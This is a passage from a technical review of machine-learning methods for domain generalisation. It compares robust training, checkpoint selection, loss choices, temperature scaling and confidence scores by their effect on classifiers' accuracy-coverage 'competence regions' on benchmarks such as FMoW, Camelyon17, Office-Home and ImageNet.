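| FMoW | 76% / 1.00 / 8% | 83% / 1.10 / 23% | 89% / 1.17 / 43% | 91% / 1.10 / 72% |
| iWildCam | 99% / 1.00 / 71% | 99% / 1.14 / 73% | 99% / 2.00 / 86% | 99% / 1.01 / 82% |

FMoW provides the best evidence that the training itself helped. ERM with Pooling CDFs and SET-COVER both produced sets averaging 1.10 labels, but SET-COVER reached the target recall in 72% of domains and ERM in 23%. ERM with Robust Conformal produced larger sets but still reached the target in only 43% of domains. The results varied a lot between the five runs, by about 22 points for SET-COVER, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

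On Camelyon, the better method depends on what the user needs. Robust Conformal reached the target recall in more domains than SET-COVER, but it averaged 1.79 labels out of two, so at most 21% of images got a single label. With SET-COVER, roughly 87% to 95% did, allowing for some empty sets. A hospital that needs 90% recall for nearly every patient would prefer Robust Conformal, although its doctors would have to examine about four fifths of the images themselves. A threshold between those of Pooling CDFs and Robust Conformal might give ERM a better compromise.

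Robust Conformal was even less informative on Amazon. With a recall target of 80%, it returned 4.4 of the five possible ratings on average, while SET-COVER returned 2.7. Both reached the target for at least 98% of reviewers. SET-COVER's advantage disappeared on artificial Gaussian data with ten features and a different covariance matrix in each domain. Robust Conformal reached 90% recall in 94% of those domains with 1.24 labels on average, and SET-COVER did so in 92% with 1.23.

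SET-COVER is a robust training method, so these results show that robust training can sometimes give much higher coverage than ERM at similar recall. They don't show this for IRM, VREx, MMD or CORAL, which Tsibulsky and colleagues tested only with single labels. Applying the Robust Conformal thresholds to a CORAL network and an ERM network would show whether CORAL's scores give smaller sets at the same recall.

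## What checkpoint, loss and confidence score change under the same training method

After choosing ERM or a robust method, a developer still has to choose which checkpoint (saved version of the network) to use, which loss to minimise and which score to threshold, and each choice can change the competence region. If these changes are larger than the difference between ERM and a robust method, that would help to explain why the Heidelberg experiment found so little difference between training methods. Most studies of these choices vary one of them without comparing ERM with robust training. The exception is the 2026 checkpoint study by Liu and colleagues, which includes ERM and four robust methods.

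### Fifty-one checkpoints from one run

A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during training. Liu and colleagues trained networks with ERM, CORAL, group DRO, IRM and VREx on PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita. They left out each of the four domains in turn and used three sets of hyperparameters and three random repeats, which gave 540 runs with 51 checkpoints each. The usual rule picks the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. Their alternative has two steps:

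1. Keep every checkpoint whose accuracy on the training domains is within 0.5 percentage points of the best.
2. Among these, pick the one with the most reliable probabilities on the same held-out data.

The rule for choosing a checkpoint uses two measures of reliability. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct class, so confident errors raise it sharply. The class-wise calibration error compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies for every class, including those the network did not predict. The rule rescales each measure from 0 for the best eligible checkpoint to 1 for the worst, then picks the checkpoint for which the larger of the two rescaled values is smallest. In this invented example, it picks B.

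| Checkpoint | Accuracy | NLL | Class-wise error | Rescaled values | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93.7% | 0.30 | 2.4 | 1.00 and 0.60 | 1.00 |
| B | 93.5% | 0.25 | 2.1 | 0.17 and 0.00 | 0.17 |
| C | 93.3% | 0.24 | 2.6 | 0.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 |
| D | 92.0% | 0.22 | 1.9 | Not eligible | |

The rule was developed on PACS, so the 360 runs on the other two datasets are a fairer test. The table gives the average change on the new domain compared with the usual rule.

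| Measure | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.21 points | −0.06 to +0.50 |
| Calibration error (× 100) | −0.240 | −0.404 to −0.090 |
| Class-wise calibration error (× 100) | −0.182 | −0.284 to −0.080 |
| NLL | −0.030 | −0.048 to −0.012 |

The probabilities improved only slightly on average. These calibration errors are averages of *squared* gaps between confidence and accuracy, so their square roots give the typical gap in percentage points. That gap fell from 16.6 to 15.7 points on Office-Home and from 30.2 to 29.8 on Terra Incognita. The Terra Incognita improvement hardly makes a network more trustworthy on a new camera, because its confidence is still wrong by about 30 points. The intervals may also be too narrow, because they treat the runs as independent although many share random seeds.

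The new rule's effect varied with the training method and the dataset. Negative log-likelihood and class-wise error both fell for all five training methods on Office-Home, but for only three on Terra Incognita and two on PACS. For ERM, the new rule raised accuracy by 0.53 points on Terra Incognita and lowered it by 0.69 points on PACS. Of the 540 runs, 76 lost at least one point of accuracy on the new domain.

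Accuracy on the training domains is a poor guide to which eligible checkpoint will do best on a new domain. Its rank correlation with accuracy on the new domain was between −0.05 and 0.14 on the three datasets. The checkpoints' reliability ranking on the training domains predicted their ranking on the new domain better on Office-Home, with a correlation of 0.51, but only weakly on PACS (0.09) and Terra Incognita (0.11). Liu and colleagues also prove that no rule based only on the training domains can always find the most accurate checkpoint, because if two checkpoints disagree about even one image, each is right about it in some possible domain.

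### High-confidence errors and coverage

The result most relevant to competence regions comes from a single case that Liu and colleagues examined after the experiment. Among answers with at least 90% confidence, the error rate was 7.09% with the usual checkpoint and 5.51% with the one chosen for reliability. But coverage was also lower with the second checkpoint, meaning fewer of its answers reached 90% confidence, and that alone may explain its lower error rate. A stricter threshold might have reduced the first checkpoint's error rate to 5.51% as well. A fair comparison would accept the same number of images from both.

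The competence region can change even when the classifier's answers stay the same. Both checkpoints mistook a lampshade for flowers in one image, but the usual checkpoint gave "flowers" a probability of 95% and the other gave it 28%. A 90% threshold would accept the error from the first checkpoint and reject it from the second. Drops this large were not typical. Among 642 images that both checkpoints got wrong in one Office-Home run, the second checkpoint was less confident in its wrong answer on 57.9% and at least as confident on the rest.

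### ERM and VREx with three checkpoint rules

Liu and colleagues report absolute calibration errors by training method only for ERM and VREx. For CORAL, group DRO and IRM, they report only the changes produced by the new rule. The ERM and VREx figures come from a separate experiment with a different checkpoint rule. This rule involves training extra networks on two of the three available domains, finding the training step at which they do best on the held-out domain, and using that step for the full network. Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation in DomainBed is based on the same idea. The calibration errors below are unsquared ECEs averaged over 36 runs.

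| Dataset | Checkpoint rule | ERM: accuracy / ECE | VREx: accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | Best accuracy | 65.8% / 11.7% | 57.6% / 13.7% |
| Office-Home | Accuracy, then reliability | 65.6% / 11.6% | 57.6% / 13.8% |
| Office-Home | Hidden training domain | 65.8% / 9.3% | 57.2% / 12.4% |
| Terra Incognita | Best accuracy | 46.2% / 32.3% | 40.5% / 26.2% |
| Terra Incognita | Accuracy, then reliability | 45.8% / 32.1% | 40.8% / 26.2% |
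| Terra Incognita | Hidden training domain | 46.2% / 28.6% | 39.9% / 22.4% |

In this table, replacing ERM with VREx raised the ECE by about 2 points on Office-Home and lowered it by about 6 on Terra Incognita. Ranking checkpoints by reliability changed the ECE by less than 0.3 points, and choosing them by testing on hidden domains lowered it by 1.3 to 3.8 points. On Terra Incognita, the training method therefore had a larger effect than any checkpoint rule, and on Office-Home its effect was about the same size as that of the best rule. These results don't support a general claim that the checkpoint matters more than the training method.

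VREx's lower ECE on Terra Incognita still doesn't show that it has a better competence region. Its accuracy was about 6 points lower than ERM's, and a network can have a smaller ECE because it is less confident in all its predictions. The VREx runs also include randomly drawn penalty weights, which could go as high as 100,000, so a tuned VREx might give quite different results. A direct comparison of the two methods' regions would need their accuracy and coverage above a threshold, which Liu and colleagues don't report.

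The advantage of hidden domains over the reliability rule is clearer. Averaged over both methods and datasets, ECE was 2.8 points higher with the reliability rule than with hidden domains (interval 1.8 to 3.7), with no clear difference in accuracy. A plausible reason is that networks keep growing more confident late in training after their accuracy on new domains has stopped improving, which would be visible on a hidden domain but barely on held-out data from familiar domains. Another of their results fits this explanation. On Office-Home, picking checkpoints by NLL alone chose earlier steps on average, around 1,700 instead of 2,600, and reduced the typical confidence gap on the new domain from 16.6 to 13.9 points, while accuracy there fell by about half a point.

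### Averaging checkpoints

SWAD averages the network's weights over a stretch of training instead of choosing one checkpoint. It selects the stretch using the loss on held-out data from the training domains. The original method averages densely along the run, whereas Liu and colleagues approximated it with one checkpoint every 100 steps. In 180 new runs on Office-Home, the averaged networks reached 62.6% accuracy on the new domain, compared with 60.9% for the usual checkpoints and 61.0% for those chosen for reliability. Averaging also gave the lowest calibration errors, with a typical gap of 14.0 points compared with 16.2 for the usual checkpoints.

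A gain of 1.8 points from the same training runs is large for this field, since no robust method beat ERM by more than one point on average in the original DomainBed comparison. But that comparison covered seven datasets, and the 1.8-point gain comes from Office-Home alone. The result also pools 180 runs of ERM and the four robust methods, so it doesn't show whether averaging helps some methods more than others.

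The gain depended on recomputing the means and variances that some ResNet layers use to rescale features. Liu and colleagues did this on training images because the values stored with one checkpoint don't fit the averaged weights. When they skipped this step, accuracy dropped to 48.4% and a few runs had enormous losses.

### Changing the training loss

The loss can also make a network less confident without any reference to domains. Roschewitz and colleagues compared the standard cross-entropy loss with several alternatives in their study of eight classification tasks. Label smoothing replaces the training target of 100% for the correct class and 0% for the others with

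1 − λ + λ/C for the correct class and λ/C for each other class,

where C is the number of classes. With λ = 0.05, as in their experiments, and seven classes, the targets are 95.7% and 0.7%. Entropy regularisation adds a reward to the objective for spreading probability over several classes. Both discourage a network from approaching 100% confidence.

Using the two together gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets for networks trained from scratch, before any later calibration. On two datasets of natural photographs, the ECE was about half that of cross-entropy. The comparison is close to like-for-like because the data and the six network designs were the same for every loss, and accuracy differed little between the losses.

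Even so, these losses may not improve a competence region. After post-hoc calibration, such as temperature scaling, no loss was consistently better than cross-entropy, and the gains under shift often came with the worse ID calibration described earlier. Starting from a large pretrained network helped more dependably, improving calibration under shift whichever calibration method was used. None of the losses was a domain-robust method, so the study doesn't show whether changing the loss helps more than replacing ERM with a method such as CORAL.

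Label smoothing might even make the competence region less reliable. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, suspect that label smoothing and mixup can make networks underconfident in a way that leaves their confidence scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Mixup was one of the six robust methods in the Heidelberg experiment, so if Cattelan and Silva are right, it could have improved the classifier's features while harming its softmax score.

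### Why rescaling barely changes the region

A competence region depends on how the score ranks the inputs. Rabanser and Papernot measure how far this ranking is from ideal with the selective classification gap, the distance between a classifier's accuracy-coverage curve and the ideal curve described earlier. For a classifier that is right on 84% of inputs, the ideal accuracy at 80% coverage is 100%, so if it reaches 93%, the gap there is 7 points.

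They trace the gap to five causes: labels that can't be predicted from the input, a classifier weaker than the best possible one, a poor ranking, limited test data, and practical problems such as imperfect optimisation and distribution shift. Their theorem bounds the gap by a sum of terms for these causes, but the bound can fail because of how they define the term for a weak classifier, so the list of causes is more useful than the bound. Suppose 40% of inputs are positive, nothing in the inputs shows which ones, and the classifier always answers "positive". At 40% coverage, its accuracy is 40% and the ideal is 100%, a gap of 60 points. With unlimited data and no shift, the theorem's terms add up to only 40 points, because the term for a weak classifier is zero even though always answering "negative" would be more accurate.

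Temperature scaling hardly affects the ranking. At temperature T, the confidence in the predicted class is

1 / (1 + Σ exp(−dⱼ/T))

where dⱼ is the distance from the highest logit to the logit of another class j. With two classes there is only one distance, and a larger distance means higher confidence at every temperature. The order of the inputs therefore never changes. On Camelyon17, which has two classes, temperature scaling would leave the region exactly as it was if the threshold always accepted 95% of ID images. The region changes only if the developer uses a fixed probability threshold, such as 90%.

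With three or more classes, changing the temperature T can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with logits of −2, −3 and −3 for one input and 0, −0.1 and −3 for another. The first input has the higher confidence at T = 1 (57.6% against 51.2%), but the second does at T = 3 (42.8% against 41.1%). They argue that such swaps are rare because they need a particular pattern of logits.

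An ensemble can rerank inputs much more freely than temperature scaling can, because each network adds new information. Suppose three networks classify two tissue images, and the first gives both a 90% probability of "tumour". Changing that network's temperature cannot separate the images. If the other two networks give 90% and 90% for the first image but 60% and 30% for the second, the average probabilities are 90% and 60%, and the ensemble ranks the first image well above the second.

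Rabanser and Papernot tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with three network designs. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE but left the gap largely unchanged, while ensembles of five networks reduced it the most. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) combines the predictions of checkpoints from a single training run and finds that this gives strong selective prediction with less computation than a full ensemble.

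### The gap in a new hospital

On Camelyon17, Rabanser and Papernot tested networks on tissue images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. The accuracy-coverage curve fell further below its ideal under this shift, as it did under stronger artificial corruptions of photographs. Rejection therefore became less effective when the classifier was making more errors. Rabanser and Papernot recommend shift-robust training as a remedy, but their experiments don't compare it with ERM.

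Cattelan and Silva also found that the ordering got worse under shift, but they attribute this to the drop in accuracy. They studied 84 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Less accurate networks ordered their answers less well even on familiar images, and the results on shifted images followed the same trend. If the same explanation holds for Camelyon17, the wider gap there may come from lower accuracy rather than a separate failure of the score, and a training method that restored accuracy in the new hospital might also restore much of the ordering.

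Their results also show that temperature can matter more than Rabanser and Papernot suggest. Their measure averages the error rate over all coverages and rescales it so that 0 means perfect ordering and 1 means random ordering. For one accurate network, EfficientNet-V2-XL, the softmax score got 0.44. Choosing the temperature that minimises NLL, as is usual, improved this to 0.35, and tuning it for selective classification improved it to 0.20. For an older network, VGG16, tuning made no difference.

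The number of classes probably accounts for much of this disagreement. Imagine two inputs with 1,000 possible classes:

| | Second-highest logit | Other 998 logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 4 below the highest | 8 below the highest | 73.9% | 99.96% |
| Input B | 2 below the highest | 15 below the highest | 88.1% | 98.2% |

A's top class has a clearer lead over the second, but 998 very unlikely classes together hold a quarter of A's probability. Lowering the temperature nearly removes their influence, so A's confidence rises above B's. This effect is much smaller when there are few classes, so temperature tuning should matter less on Camelyon17 (two classes) or PACS (seven) than on DomainNet (345).

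The best confidence score for EfficientNet-V2-XL was a normalised maximum logit, which subtracts the average logit, divides by a measure of the logits' overall size and takes the largest result. With the original softmax score, no threshold brought the network's error rate down to 2%. With the normalised logit, the network reached 2% while answering 55.3% of the images. The network's answers were identical under both scores, and only their confidence ranking changed. This difference in coverage is much larger than any shown between ERM and a robust method at equal accuracy on unseen domains.

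### Learning from the classifier's errors

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, propose scores that use examples the classifier got wrong. They start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the classifier's answer is right or wrong, and the best score is the likelihood ratio

p_c(x) / p_w(x)

where p_c and p_w describe how often inputs like x occur among the right and wrong answers. Of all rules that keep a given share of the right answers, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong ones.

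For example, a classifier might be right on 800 of 1,000 images of three kinds:

| Kind of image | Right | Wrong | Likelihood ratio | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 400 | 20 | 0.50 / 0.10 = 5.0 | 95% |
| Blurred | 300 | 60 | 0.375 / 0.30 = 1.25 | 83% |
| Dark | 100 | 120 | 0.125 / 0.60 = 0.21 | 45% |

The ratio ranks the images, and inputs in general, in the same order as the classifier's chance of labelling them correctly. The lemma therefore agrees with the older rule of accepting the inputs most likely to be labelled correctly. The practical contribution is a new way to estimate that order.

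The Δ-KNN score compares two distances. If u is the distance from an input to its k-th nearest neighbour among correctly classified training examples, and v is the same distance among misclassified ones, the basic score is log(v/u). Suppose two images both have u = 0.2, but v is 0.8 for one and 0.1 for the other. Their scores are 1.39 and −0.69, so the classifier's prediction for the second image is much less trustworthy. Deep-KNN ignores whether the neighbours were classified correctly, so it could give both images the same score.

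Heng and Soh compared confidence scores on fixed classifiers, using the same 0-to-1 measure of ordering as Cattelan and Silva. The table averages the results for two pretrained models, CLIP and EVA, over several ImageNet test sets. The last column is for a language model that predicts the star ratings of reviews under a shift.

| Score | CLIP | EVA | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.387 | 0.264 | 0.401 |
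| Nearest neighbours | 0.474 | 0.282 | 0.711 |
| Logit gap | 0.200 | 0.172 | 0.410 |
| Δ-KNN | 0.225 | 0.188 | 0.412 |
| Δ-KNN plus logit gap | 0.163 | 0.166 | 0.394 |

The combined score reached 0.163 for CLIP and 0.166 for EVA, the best result in the table for each model. Most of the improvement over softmax came from the logit gap, the difference between the two highest logits, which needs no stored examples. On the reviews, the logit gap was slightly worse than softmax and the combined score was only slightly better, so neither score gives large gains on every kind of data.

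These comparisons of scores are fair because the classifier stays the same, but the test sets mix ordinary ImageNet photographs with shifted images. A score can do well partly by ranking photographs above sketches, even if it doesn't separate the sketches the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. The Heidelberg experiment used a harder test, measuring accuracy on the new domain alone. Δ-KNN also needs misclassified examples, and a network trained on PACS misclassifies only about 6% of held-out images from its training domains. Those few examples may look nothing like the cartoons it gets wrong.

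### Coverage at the original accuracy

The most direct way to measure a region's size is to fix the accuracy and compare the coverage. Cattelan and Silva took a ResNet-50 with 80.8% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images and measured what share of shifted images it could answer while keeping that accuracy. The ImageNet-C images have the second of five levels of corruption, and ImageNetV2 is a newly collected test set. The last column is the accuracy on all images divided by 80.8%.

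| Test images | Accuracy on all images | Coverage with softmax | With tuned temperature | With normalised logit | With a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, level 2 | 58.9% | 52.3% | 55.9% | 58.6% | 72.9% |
| ImageNetV2 | 69.8% | 76.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% | 86.3% |

On the corrupted photographs, replacing softmax with the normalised logit let the network classify 63 more images per 1,000 at the same 80.8% accuracy, about 51 of them correctly. Cattelan and Silva tuned the score only on ordinary photographs, so a developer could tune it without corrupted ones. But finding the threshold that gives exactly this accuracy requires labels for the corrupted photographs, so a threshold set in advance might not achieve these figures.

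This is the measurement that the Heidelberg comparison of training methods lacks, though here it covers one network and varies only the score.

After Cattelan and Silva tuned the confidence score of each of the 84 ImageNet classifiers, a classifier's selective performance on ordinary images depended almost entirely on its full-coverage accuracy. If the same held for domain generalisation, ERM and a robust method with equal accuracy on a new domain would have nearly equal competence regions after tuning, and robust training would enlarge the region mainly by preventing errors. Spurious correlations could break this pattern because they produce confident errors concentrated in particular groups. Group DRO reduced those errors when it had group labels.
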